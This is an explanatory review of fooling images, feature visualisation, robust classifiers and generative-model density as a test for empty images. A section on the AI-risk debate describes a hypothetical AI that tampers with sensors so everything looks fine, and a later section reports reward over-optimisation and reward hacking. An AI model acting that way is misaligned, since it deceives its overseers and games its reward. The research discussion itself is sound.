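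Geirhos and colleagues added a small detector to a network to tell photographs from images made by gradient ascent. The task is easy because gradient ascent starts from noise and never passes through anything like a photograph, and the detector was right 99.49% of the time. They also added a new unit that repeats the response of a feather unit for photographs and the response of a doughnut unit for all other images. Gradient ascent on the new unit therefore produces a doughnut, although among photographs the unit responds only to feathers. With a small change to the design, gradient ascent produced the *Mona Lisa* instead. Replacing a whole output layer in this way lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

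Ordinary networks aren't deliberately altered in this way, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified one, Inception-V1. They compared each layer's response to the optimised picture of a class with its response to photographs of that class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The optimised pictures scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third. This fits what Kumano and colleagues found in VGG16, where sparse fooling images land near photographs of their class in the second-last layer. An optimised image may produce late features similar to those of a photograph even though earlier layers process the two differently.

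Their theoretical result sets a more general limit on using optimised images to predict a network's response to other images. At best, optimisation finds the images with the highest and lowest responses, and the values of those responses. For any method of predicting from this information, there is a network with the same extremes for which some prediction is wrong by at least half the full range. Always guessing the midpoint would do no worse. This result concerns the worst case, so it rules out a guarantee of accurate predictions but does not show that pictures from trained networks usually mislead.

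This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know how a network recognises real lions, and Geirhos and colleagues recommend using such pictures to explore ideas, not to confirm them. It matters less when the question is why one particular canvas scored 99%, because that canvas is itself the input to be explained. A mane-like texture in it is a plausible cause of the score, and the next step is to erase the texture and see how far the logit falls.

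### Human tests with fooling images

Researchers usually decide by eye whether people can recognise a fooling image, but Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested this experimentally in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. They told participants that a machine had labelled each image and asked them to work out the label. Four of the eight experiments used the same 48 CPPN images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved for AlexNet, and another used eight of that group's static images. Each of these five experiments started with 200 participants.

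Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the share of participants who agreed with the network more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers recalculated the results as average agreement, the share of images on which a participant chose the network's label.

| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
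| CPPN image: network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| CPPN image: network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| CPPN image: guess the network's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| CPPN image: "What is this?", 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static: match a label to one of eight images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |

The two middle columns differ so much because even a small advantage over chance counts as agreement in the first. With 48 images and 48 labels, someone guessing at random matches the network on one image on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing, plus half of those with exactly one. By that rule, about 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing with the network. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched the network on 24 or more images.

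Agreement also varied between images. On 21 of the 48 images it was at or below chance, while one image labelled "chainlink fence" looks like a chain-link fence. For many others, people seem to have used a colour or a curve to rule out unsuitable labels. Dujmović and colleagues tested this with ten of the images and four labels for each. When the three wrong labels were random, average agreement was 49.8%. When the wrong labels shared an obvious feature with the image, it fell to 28.5%, where guessing would give 25%. For example, an image with a glowing orange curve was shown with the choices "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The network had all of these labels available and was more than 99% confident of "volcano".

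The researchers picked the rival labels by eye to make the task hard, so 28.5% is not a typical rate either. Judging by the two figures together, people seem to see some of what the network responds to, but not enough to single out one class. Zhou and Firestone argue that people can notice that a cloud resembles a dog and still know it is a cloud, whereas a classifier has to give the best available label and cannot indicate that the image only resembles a dog. Their argument is close to the closed-set view, but it does not explain why the network is so confident.

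The results for static are the most relevant to empty images, and they conflict. Participants in the original study did better than chance on all eight static images. Zhou and Firestone mention that a small object, often near the centre, is visible on very close inspection. Accuracy also rose over the eight trials, which they attribute to practice. But all eight images stayed on the screen, so participants could also have improved by ruling out images they had already confidently matched. Elimination alone would not raise the accuracy of someone who was only guessing above 12.5%, so participants must have seen something in at least some of the images.

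Dujmović and colleagues then made new static with gradients, using the AlexNet and ResNet-18 images described earlier. Participants saw three of these images beside photographs of the target class and chose the best match. Their agreement with both networks was at chance, and no single image was matched reliably more often than that. Agreement was also at chance for the evolved static that LeNet had labelled as digits. Whether people can see anything in optimised static therefore seems to depend on the search method used to make it.

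Features that many networks share may not be visible to people either. In their last experiment, Dujmović and colleagues used 20 images to which at least nine of ten ImageNet networks gave the same label with high confidence. When people chose among closely competing labels, they picked the networks' label slightly less often than chance.

### Averaging noise by response

Researchers can find out what an observer responds to without optimising any image. They show the observer many random noise images, record the answer to each, and average the images that got the same answer. Some noise images resemble the observer's idea of the target slightly more than others. The resemblance is far too weak to see in one image but adds up over thousands. Psychologists call the resulting average, or the difference between two such averages, a classification image.

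Frédéric Gosselin and Philippe Schyns used this method with people in 2003. Their observers believed they were detecting a letter S in images that were pure noise. Sorting the images by the observers' answers and averaging them gave a pattern that resembled an S. The letter came from what the observers expected to see, and anyone who inspects a perturbation knowing its target may also see what they expect.

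*White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (Borji and Lin, 2019) applied the method to classifiers. A calculation for a linear classifier with two classes shows why it works. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the images have 784 pixels, and all weights are the same size. The average of the noise images with one label then contains the pattern of weights at a strength of about 0.028 per pixel. With 5,000 images in the average, the leftover noise is about 0.014, half the strength of the pattern. With 500,000 images, the leftover noise falls to about 0.0014, and the pattern is 20 times as strong as the noise.

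Borji and Lin gave a million noise images to a convolutional network that was 99.2% accurate on MNIST. It labelled most of them "8", whereas the maxout network tested by Goodfellow and colleagues had never done so. Borji and Lin then averaged the noise images given each label. The averages for 0 to 7 were easy to recognise as digits. When all ten averages were fed back to the network, it labelled every one correctly except the 8, which it labelled "2". Weighting the noise images by confidence made little difference, so the pattern did not depend on a few images that the network had labelled with near certainty.

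They also used the averages as templates, giving each real test digit the label of the template it matched best. Guessing would be right 10% of the time on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

| Averages from | Recognisable to people? | Accuracy as templates |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | Yes, for most digits | 25.8% |
| Logistic regression, MNIST | No | 47.6% |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | No | 23.7% |

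The averages that looked like digits worked less well as templates than those from logistic regression, which people could not read but which contained more usable information about the classes. This may be because averaging recovers the weights of a linear model well but only roughly approximates a deep one. Whether an average looks like a digit is therefore an unreliable measure of how much usable information it contains, as the 3-versus-7 example also suggested.

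The method found little on ImageNet. With noise that contained faint structure from CIFAR-10 photographs, templates from the best network, ResNet-152, classified 0.18% of photographs correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The network never used 564 of the 1,000 labels on the million noise images. The test was unfavourable because Borji and Lin used images of 32 by 32 pixels on networks trained with images of 224 by 224. They expect better results with more samples.

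### Controls for a sound inspection

Someone who wants to inspect an optimised canvas can avoid many of these problems in the way they prepare the pictures.

1. Save the starting image, subtract exactly that image, and report the range of values in the perturbation before any rescaling.
2. Use the same scale, sign and cut-off for every class, chosen before looking at the results.
3. Repeat the search from several starts, and show single runs next to the average.
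4. Show a random selection of classes. Dujmović and colleagues took two CPPN images for each of ten classes, one that people had voted most like the class and one least like it. The network was equally confident about both sets, but human agreement was well above chance for one set and below it for the other.
5. Feed the processed picture back to the network. If cleaning up the perturbation removes its effect on the score, the clean picture does not explain the score.

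To tell whether a visible pattern comes from what the network learned, the same search and display should also be run on a network with random, untrained weights. Gradient ascent works on any weights, so it will still produce a picture. Any edges, blobs or grid in that picture come from the network's design, the search or the display, rather than from learning about lions. An untrained network may need much larger changes to reach 99% confidence, so the two networks' perturbations should be compared at equal size.

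A network trained on shuffled labels is a stricter control. It learns from the same photographs, but with their labels reassigned at random, so the label "lion" is unrelated to what a photograph shows. If its "lion" canvas shows fur and eyes as clearly as the ordinary network's does, these patterns are common to photographs in general. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced checks with random weights and random labels for saliency maps, which mark the pixels that influence a decision. Geirhos and colleagues report that many saliency methods have failed simple checks, and that feature visualisation had no good checks when they began their work.

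The viewers need controls as well. They should not know the target, and they should describe what they see before they are given any labels, which would suggest what to look for. They can then make a forced choice between the target label and rivals that share its obvious colours and shapes. The test images should also include unaltered noise, canvases from the untrained and shuffled networks, and canvases aimed at other classes, all displayed in the same way. If viewers find a lion as often in these as in the canvas that scored 99% for "lion", the lion probably comes from the viewers rather than the image, like the S in the noise.

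## Whether a classifier can generate the concept it recognises

Using gradient ascent to raise an ordinary classifier's "lion" score usually produces an image in which people see no lion. Perhaps the network has no real concept of a lion and has learned only cues that separate lions from the other classes. Or perhaps it has learned what lions look like, but adjusting each pixel independently is a poor way to turn that knowledge into an image.

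If the search is at fault, a better search on the same network should produce recognisable lions. If the network is at fault, even the simple search should produce them on a network trained differently. Researchers have tried both changes, and each makes the pictures much more recognisable.

### Pictures from a robust classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, kept the simple search and changed the network. They trained a ResNet-50 to minimise its loss on worst-case perturbed photographs,

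E[max over δ of L(x + δ, y)]

where L is the training loss and δ is any perturbation up to a fixed total length. For ImageNet the limit was 3. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 0.008 per value, or two steps on an 8-bit scale. They then made pictures of a class in three steps.

1. Calculate the mean and covariance of the class's training photographs, after shrinking them by a factor of four. The covariance records which pixel values tend to rise and fall together.
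2. Draw a random image from a bell curve with that mean and covariance, and enlarge it to full size.
3. Take 60 gradient steps that raise the probability of the class, keeping the total change within a length of 40.

The starting image therefore already has the typical colours and rough layout of its class, unlike a blank or plain noise image. A length of 40 lets the search change each value by only about 0.1 on average. A picture of a green snake may be convincing partly because the starting image was already green.

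Santurkar and colleagues show randomly selected results and describe them as diverse and realistic. They also report the Inception score, which is high when an ordinary ImageNet classifier labels each picture confidently and the labels vary across the set. The table compares their method with two generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN trains a generator to make pictures that a second network, the discriminator, cannot distinguish from real ones.

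| Inception score | Real training images | BigGAN | WGAN-GP | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11.2 | 9.2 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| ImageNet | 331.9 | 233.1 | 11.6 | 259.0 |

The robust classifier beat BigGAN on ImageNet by Inception Score, but that score rises when a network labels images confidently, as networks also do with fooling images. Santurkar and colleagues make the same point, calling their samples "essentially adversarial examples" that other networks are also likely to label confidently. Their method did worse than BigGAN on the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares the features of generated and real pictures, scoring 36.0 against 7.4, where lower is better. Its pictures contain recognisable features of their class, but as a set they are much less like photographs than BigGAN's.

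The robust classifier labelled only 45% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 57.4% for AlexNet, yet it produced far more recognisable pictures of the classes. The quality of the pictures a network produces is therefore a poor measure of how well it recognises the classes.

Robust training also doesn't guarantee that a network learns the right concept. Santurkar and colleagues robustly trained a classifier on only horses and zebras, with a limit on how much each pixel could be changed. The classifier seemed to associate "horse" with blue sky, and gradient ascent failed to turn zebras into plausible horses. Robust training discourages a network from using faint cues, but blue sky is easy to see and may separate the two classes well.

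### Why robust training makes gradients look like objects

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) treats the small part of image space that photographs fill as a smooth surface, or manifold. Any small change to a photograph then splits into an on-manifold part, which leads to another plausible photograph, and an off-manifold part, which leads away from photographs. Darkening a lion's mane is mostly on-manifold, while adding static is mostly off-manifold.

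The gradient of a class score f splits in the same way. If u is weak random noise with variance σ² per value, the score changes by about ∇f·u, and the average squared change is σ²‖∇f‖². Noise restricted to off-manifold directions gives σ²‖∇f_off‖², where ∇f_off is the off-manifold part of the gradient. Dividing one by the other gives

sensitivity to off-manifold noise / sensitivity to all noise = ‖∇f_off‖² / ‖∇f‖²

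If a network's score hardly reacts to off-manifold noise, its gradient must lie almost entirely along the manifold. For example, if the on-manifold part of the gradient has length 3 and the off-manifold part has length 4, the off-manifold part makes up 16/25, or 64%, of the squared length. If training shortens the off-manifold part to 1, its share falls to 10%, and a gradient step changes the photograph mostly in ways that real photographs vary.

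The usual methods of robust training penalise sensitivity in every direction equally, so it isn't obvious why they would reduce off-manifold sensitivity more than on-manifold sensitivity. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the network needs some on-manifold sensitivity to tell the classes apart, so removing it raises the classification loss. Removing off-manifold sensitivity doesn't raise the loss on the training photographs.

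They also argue from linear models, where a penalty on large weights makes the weights a weighted sum of training images. If all the images lie in a flat subspace, so do the weights. But when there are more images than pixel values, the images can span the whole space, which leaves the weights unrestricted. That is the case for ImageNet, so the linear argument offers little help there.

The experiments are more convincing. Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods and increasing amounts of robust training. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them, to estimate which changes were on-manifold. With little robust training, the networks reacted more strongly to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold ones. More robust training reduced the off-manifold sensitivity, while the on-manifold sensitivity stayed about the same.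 Beyond a certain point, both sensitivities fell and accuracy dropped steeply.

To judge whether the classifiers' gradients looked right, the researchers compared them with those of a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise from images. The diffusion model estimates ∇ln p(x|y), the direction that makes an image x more probable for its class y. The similarity rose with robust training up to an intermediate amount, then declined. Networks in this middle range were accurate and insensitive to off-manifold changes.

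This supports their explanation, though the similarity measure relies on features from AlexNet, which is easy to fool. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have not rigorously proved that robust training produces off-manifold robustness. *MAGIC* (2022), which makes pictures with a mildly robust classifier, mentions a rival conjecture that robust training leads networks to learn more high-level features, though both explanations could be true.

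The explanation applies to gradients at photographs, not at a blank canvas. Srinivas and colleagues note that even an ideal classifier is undefined away from the data manifold, where every class has zero probability, unless the data is first spread out by adding noise. The theory therefore doesn't predict what the first gradient step from a blank canvas will look like.

By their second theorem, an ideal classifier's gradient is zero in any part of an image that is independent of the label. If backgrounds are independent of the class, gradient ascent on an ideal classifier would change the lion and leave the background unchanged. A complete and varied scene would have to come from somewhere else, such as the starting image.

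### Direct Ascent Synthesis

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, made the opposite change, keeping existing networks and altering the search. They used CLIP, the model that matches images with captions, and raised the similarity between an image and a text such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland". Instead of adjusting pixels directly, their method builds the image from components at many resolutions,

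I = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ resize(Pᵣ))

where Pᵣ is a component of r by r pixels, with r ranging from 1 to 224. Each component is enlarged to 224 by 224 before the sum, and the tanh function keeps every value between 0 and 1. The search adjusts all the components together for 100 steps. At each step it averages the gradients over 32 copies of the image, each with added noise and a random shift of up to 56 pixels, and over three CLIP models.

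To see why the resolutions matter, suppose that enlarging a 28 by 28 component just copies each value over a block of 8 by 8 pixels. The gradient for one value is then the sum of the gradients for its 64 pixels. If these are all equal, a step on the component changes the block 64 times as much as the same step on the pixels would. If half are positive and half are equally negative, as in static, they cancel and the component doesn't change.

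The finest component still has one value for every pixel and colour, so the search could in principle reach any pattern of static, including one that fools the classifier. But the components make broad shapes grow much faster than fine patterns.

The added noise has a different effect, because averaging a score over noisy copies of an image is the same as replacing the network with a smoothed version of itself. Direct Ascent Synthesis therefore changes the network, in a sense, as well as the search, even though CLIP's weights stay fixed. Randomised smoothing is also one of the robust training methods that Srinivas and colleagues studied.

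The resulting pictures include recognisable volcanoes, winter streets and national flags. Fort and Whitaker conclude that "seeds of generation" are hidden in all discriminative models. But their experiments mainly concern CLIP, which learns from captions that can mention settings, styles and several objects at once. A classifier with 1,000 labels is less likely to learn these things, so their conclusion may not apply to it.

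*What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) also started from random noise and guided the search with penalty terms and random changes to the image. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) adopts Direct Ascent Synthesis because unconstrained pixel searches can find patterns that depend on one model's peculiarities and transfer poorly to others.

### How much of the picture comes from the network

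Fort and Whitaker compare three versions of the search on CLIP. Adjusting pixels directly gives a noise-like pattern. Adding the shifts, the noise and the extra models gives some structure but no coherent picture. Also adding the resolutions gives a natural-looking picture. The network's knowledge is the same in all three cases, so an unrecognisable result from a pixel search is not evidence that the network lacks it.

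The comparison uses the same network throughout, so it doesn't show how much the search contributes and how much CLIP does. Fort and Whitaker point out that the fine detail in their pictures weakens with scale as it does in natural images. They attribute this to the mixture of resolutions, so it is little evidence about CLIP. They judge the pictures by eye, without a measure such as FID.

Other results show that much of the content does come from CLIP. The same search produced a recognisable Swiss cross for one prompt and Brazil's pattern of stars for another, and the search contains no information about flags. Fort and Whitaker also used CLIP to reduce photographs to lists of 512 numbers, then searched for images that matched each list. The resulting images recovered the main objects, layout and colours, so the 512 numbers must have contained these details. Some CLIP models gave much worse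 pictures than others for no obvious reason, which also suggests that the search alone isn't enough.

A better ablation would run every version of the search on several networks: an ordinary classifier, a robust one, a trained CLIP and a CLIP with random weights. It would measure separately whether the pictures look like photographs and whether people can name what they show. If the random CLIP gave smooth, natural-looking textures that nobody could name, the natural look would come from the search and the content from training. It would also test the resolutions without shifts or noise, since Fort and Whitaker's comparison adds the resolutions last.

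In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) used a classifier's gradients to steer a diffusion model towards pictures of a given class. They then replaced the ordinary classifier with a robust one, which gave better pictures for the same class and random seed. The diffusion model made the pictures look like photographs in both cases, so the improvement must have come from the classifier's gradients.

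### The highest-scoring image and a typical one

Even a perfect search on a perfect classifier might not produce a typical lion. In the earlier example with two bell curves, the correct probability of the right-hand class keeps rising well beyond its typical members. The highest-scoring input is the one that most strongly indicates the class over other classes, so it exaggerates the class's differences from those classes. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports this exaggeration in pictures optimised for concepts such as "cat" and "pool table".

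Generative models have a similar problem. Suppose each of an image's 150,528 values comes independently from a bell curve centred on mid-grey. The most probable image is plain grey, yet almost every sample is static, about 388 standard deviations away from it, because there are vastly more static images, even though each is far less probable than the grey one.

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched for the images to which diffusion models assign the highest probability density. They often found cartoon-like drawings or blurry pictures, even when the training data contained no such images. The same models produce realistic pictures when sampled in the usual way. A model of a class can therefore be good even if its highest-density image looks odd.

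The successful methods do not necessarily reach the highest score. Direct Ascent Synthesis stops after 100 steps, and Santurkar and colleagues kept their generated pictures close to a class-like starting image. Fort and Whitaker also had to lower the weight of images similar to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition", because CLIP could otherwise give a high score to an image with the prompt written in it.

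In another experiment, Santurkar and colleagues went much further, taking 500 steps from photographs of other classes towards a target class and allowing a total change of up to 300. This limit hardly restricts the search, since the distance from mid-grey to pure white is only 194. The results still resembled the target class, so images that a robust classifier scores very highly can be recognisable, at least when the search starts from a photograph.

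### Generated faces in the debate over AI risk

The difference between a maximum and a typical sample matters in a debate about whether advanced AI systems could learn human values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had argued that value is fragile because leaving a single component, such as boredom, out of an AI system's goals could produce a future that people would consider almost worthless. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) replies that human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose is clearly wrong. Yet machine learning systems that generate faces almost never leave out the nose.

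Grace thinks leaving out a whole component is the kind of mistake people make when they write a description from memory, while a system that learns from many examples makes smaller errors. She thinks that if AI systems learned her values as well as they have learned faces, they might act on those values better than she does. She also argues that small errors need not be catastrophic, because people's values already differ.

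Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, accept that some small errors are harmless. Suppose a learned score U′ is never more than ε away from the true value U. If s′ is the outcome with the highest learned score and s* is the truly best outcome, then

U(s′) ≥ U′(s′) − ε ≥ U′(s*) − ε ≥ U(s*) − 2ε

so choosing by the learned score loses at most 2ε. They worry about a different kind of error, where the score is nearly right in ordinary situations and badly wrong in a few others. Their example is an AI system that tampers with sensors so that everything looks fine to people. A score learned from human approval could rate this highly.

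They reply that the face example shows only that AI can sample from an existing distribution. Nobody has examples of superhuman performance to sample from, so they expect developers to optimise a learned score instead. The corresponding test is to search for the image that a face detector scores highest, which they say is not a face.

That holds for many ordinary classifiers under a pixel search, but the experiments with robust classifiers show that it doesn't hold for every learned score. The worry remains, because the robust classifier that linked horses to blue sky still had the wrong target. Grace's example is still good evidence that a network can learn a complicated concept from data. Jenner and Treutlein dispute whether the learned concept would stay reliable when a system searches for the highest-scoring outcome.

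*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the concern with a text generator that has three possible outputs, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. The learned reward mixes true acceptability with a spurious score, and the rare output gets the highest reward mainly because of the spurious part. A single sample will be the rare output 2% of the time, but someone who draws 100 samples and keeps the one with the highest reward will get it 87% of the time, even though the generator and the reward are the same.

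### Measurements of over-optimised rewards

Developers of language and image models already optimise learned scores. They train a reward model to predict which outputs people prefer, then train another model to produce outputs that the reward model rates highly. To detect over-optimisation, researchers compare the reward model's score with a "gold" score that training doesn't use.

In a 2023 experiment, Gao and colleagues used a fixed gold model in place of human judges. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold model's reward at first rose with the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's outputs had moved from the original model's, but then declined as optimisation continued.

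*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar pattern for rewards based on rubrics, or lists of grading criteria. In a medical test, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 of training and then fell, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The final gap of 44 percentage points implies that the gold score ended at about 28%, only about three points below its peak. In a science test, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

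Image generators are a closer comparison to fooling images because their reward is also a learned score for pictures. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), the proxy and a held-out score rose together early in training, but the held-out score later stalled or fell. The generator began adding people who were not in the prompt and drifted towards an anime style. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that various reward models gave high scores to pictures with visible artefacts, and that combining several rewards only partly solved the problem.

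These failures are pictures with something wrong in them, whereas a pixel search often produces static. This is probably because training starts from a generator that already makes realistic pictures, so the first errors it finds are those the generator can easily produce. Limiting the search to realistic pictures changes how the errors look but doesn't make the score correct.

Over-optimisation isn't inevitable either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant is wrong about every output but ranks them all correctly, so optimising it does no harm. Damage depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the outputs that optimisation selects. A proxy's average accuracy on ordinary outputs is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform under a strong search.

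Retraining the scoring model on the new outputs can help. A GAN does this continually, updating the discriminator as the generator learns to produce images that it misclassifies, which is partly why its faces look real. For reward models, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining with new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but that the gains shrink with each round. A discriminator can also always compare generated faces with real photographs. Developers who want outputs better than every existing example have no equivalent reference and must depend on people to judge the new outputs correctly.

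## Whether generative models recognise that an image is empty

In 2014 Nguyen and colleagues predicted that checking an image's probability density, p(x), might expose fooling images, but they could not test this because the generative models of the time did not scale to images as large as ImageNet's. In later tests on small photographs, generative models gave static a very low density, as predicted, but gave blank images a higher density than the photographs they had trained on.

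The word "generative" covers several abilities, and a model may have one without the others. It may be able to assign a density to a given image, produce new images, or reject an image that contains none of its classes. The 2014 prediction assumes that a model that can assign densities will also be able to reject such images.

### An early test on adversarial digits

Goodfellow and colleagues examined a related hypothesis, that generative training would teach a model to tell real inputs from fake ones and to be confident only about the real ones. They used a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, a generative network that mislabelled 0.88% of MNIST digits. Most other generative models needed a separate discriminative classifier to classify this accurately, so a failure in one of them could have come from the classifier rather than the generative model.

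When Goodfellow and colleagues changed each pixel by up to 0.25, the Boltzmann machine mislabelled 97.5% of the digits and an ordinary maxout network 89.4%. They conclude that being generative is not enough to prevent these errors, although some other kind of generative training might still help.

This counterexample concerns adversarial digits, not blank or noise images. It also measures the labels, which depend on p(y|x), whereas the 2014 prediction was about p(x). The Boltzmann machine might have given the altered digits a low density even though it mislabelled them.

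### Blank images with higher density than photographs

A more direct test came from Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They mainly used Glow, an invertible network that turns an image x into an equally long list of numbers, f(x), which training pushes towards a standard bell curve. The density of the image is then

ln p(x) = ln p_z(f(x)) + ln |det ∂f/∂x|

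where p_z is the density of the bell curve and the second term measures how much f stretches the space around x. Glow can calculate both terms exactly.

The results are in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image. A lower number means a higher density.

| Glow trained on | Its own test images | Another dataset | Plain image | Random image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
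| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) | 0.59 (mid-grey) | 15.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) | 0.34 (black) | 8.69 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the gap between 3.46 and 0.59 bits per value adds up to about 8,800 bits. Glow therefore gave the grey image a density roughly 2⁸⁸⁰⁰ times that of a typical photograph from the dataset it was trained on. A rule that rejects low-density images would accept the grey image before any of the photographs.

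The same rule would work for static, but this is easy to achieve. If each value in a noise image is equally likely to be any of 256 levels, such images have an entropy of 8 bits per value, and no model can average fewer bits than that on them. Any model that averages 3.5 bits per value on photographs must therefore give this noise a lower density on average.

Two other kinds of generative model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs also gave house numbers a higher density than the photographs. One was a PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, and the other was a variational autoencoder (VAE), which describes images through a short list of hidden variables. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models made almost no difference. When a Glow model was trained on house numbers instead, it gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower density than house numbers.

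### Why smooth images can have high density

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the ranking by comparing how much the datasets vary. If two datasets have the same average image, the difference in their average log density is approximately

E_q[ln p(x)] − E_d[ln p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr[H(Σ_q − Σ_d)]

where d is the training data, q is the other dataset, the Σs are their covariances, and H contains the second derivatives of the log density at the shared average. For a simplified Glow, they show that the density curves downwards away from the average, so the dataset with less variation gets the higher density. House numbers have less variance than CIFAR-10 photographs in all three colour channels (49.6 against 61.9 in red, for example, summed over the pixels).

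A set of identical mid-grey images is the extreme case of this argument because it has no variance. Nalisnick and colleagues also moved the pixels of real images towards mid-grey and found that the density assigned to them rose. They call the approximation crude, and it is less informative about a bright red canvas, whose colour is far from the average.

Smoothness can explain why a model assigns high density to blank images of any colour. Suppose a model's differences between neighbouring values follow a normal distribution centred on zero. In a blank image every difference is zero, where the density is highest. In a typical sample the squared difference averages one variance, which makes the log density lower than the blank image's by 0.72 bits per value, or about 2,200 bits over a CIFAR-10 image. The blank image therefore has the highest density, yet the model would almost never produce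 it, just as a model with independent pixel values almost never produces plain grey.

A model may be right to assign high density to a blank image. If one training picture in a million were completely grey, perhaps because of a lens cap, a perfect model would assign that exact image a probability of one in a million, which is 20 bits in total. Glow needs about 10,600 bits to encode a typical CIFAR-10 photograph, because any exact photograph is one of an enormous number of possible ones. The mistake is using density to decide whether an image belongs with the training data.

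Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) make a similar argument in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. They distinguish the areas of highest density from the typical set, where nearly all of a model's samples fall. Their test compares an input's likelihood with the likelihoods that are normal for the model, so an input can fail because its likelihood is too high. The test detected the unfamiliar images in several of the cases where the simple rule had failed.

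Such a test should catch most blank images, but if it used only density, it would accept some faint static. As static loses contrast and fades to plain grey, the density Glow assigns it rises from far below that of photographs to far above it. The density changes continuously with the pixels, so at some contrast it must equal the average for photographs.

### Correcting for complexity

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, also turned a noise image into a blank one in steps. They replaced each block of the image with its average colour, using blocks 2, 4, 8, 16 and finally 32 pixels wide, the full width of the image. Glow, again trained on CIFAR-10, assigned the image a higher density at every step. Among the twelve datasets they compared, plain-colour images had the highest average density and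 noise images the lowest.

They measured complexity by the size of the file that a lossless compressor produces. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between log density and file size was between −0.90 and −0.96, depending on the model and the compressor. To a large extent, then, these densities recorded how easily an image compresses. Serrà and colleagues therefore subtract the compressed size L(x), also in bits per value:

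S(x) = −log₂ p(x) / D − L(x)

where D is the number of values. They treat the compressor as a second, general-purpose model of images. A positive S means that the compressor describes the image in fewer bits than the trained model does, so the image probably comes from somewhere else.

Suppose a compressor uses 4.5 bits per value for a photograph, 8 for static and almost none for a blank grey canvas. With the Glow averages in the earlier table, S is about −1.0 for the photograph, 7.8 for the static and 0.6 for the canvas. Blank images and noise both score higher than the photograph, so the score can flag both, although their densities are at opposite extremes.

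The table gives results for a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. Each number is the AUC for ranking the listed images as more unusual than the training photographs. The middle column scores each image by how far its log density is from the average in either direction, which is a simple version of the typicality idea.

| Test images | Low density | Unusual density | Corrected score S |
|---|---|---|---|
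| Plain colours | 2.4% | 96.3% | 100% |
| Random noise | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| House numbers | 8.3% | 84.5% | 95.0% |
| Faces | 62.1% | 45.8% | 86.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 58.2% | 57.6% | 73.6% |

For plain colours, the correction turns an almost completely reversed ranking into a perfect one. The results on photographs are weaker. CIFAR-10 photographs that the model had not trained on score 61.8%, when the ideal would be 50%, so part of the 73.6% for CIFAR-100 may only reflect that those pictures were also new to the model. With the older PNG format as the compressor, the result for house numbers falls to 78.7%.

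These images were not optimised. A search that starts from a black canvas and adds scattered dots makes the image harder to compress and probably lowers its density. It is an open question whether S would still stand out after a search that targeted both S and a classifier's label.

### One generative model per digit

Rejecting an image also requires a rule that turns low density into low confidence. Schott, Rauber and colleagues built such a rule into a digit classifier in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018). They trained ten VAEs, one on each digit, and classified a new image in three steps.

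1. For each digit, search the VAE's hidden variables for the setting that best accounts for the image. The search tries 8,000 random settings and improves the best one with 50 gradient steps.
2. Calculate ℓ_y(x), an estimated lower bound on ln p(x|y), from how closely the best reconstruction matches the image and how unusual its hidden variables are.
3. Turn the ten values into probabilities with a modified softmax:

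p(y|x) = (exp(αℓ_y) + η) / Σ_c (exp(αℓ_c) + η)

Here α is a scale learned from data and η is a small positive constant. Without η, the formula would be an ordinary softmax, and an image that fits every digit badly could still get a confident label if it fits one slightly better than the others. Adding η prevents this. Schott and colleagues chose its value to give a median confidence of 90% on clean test digits.

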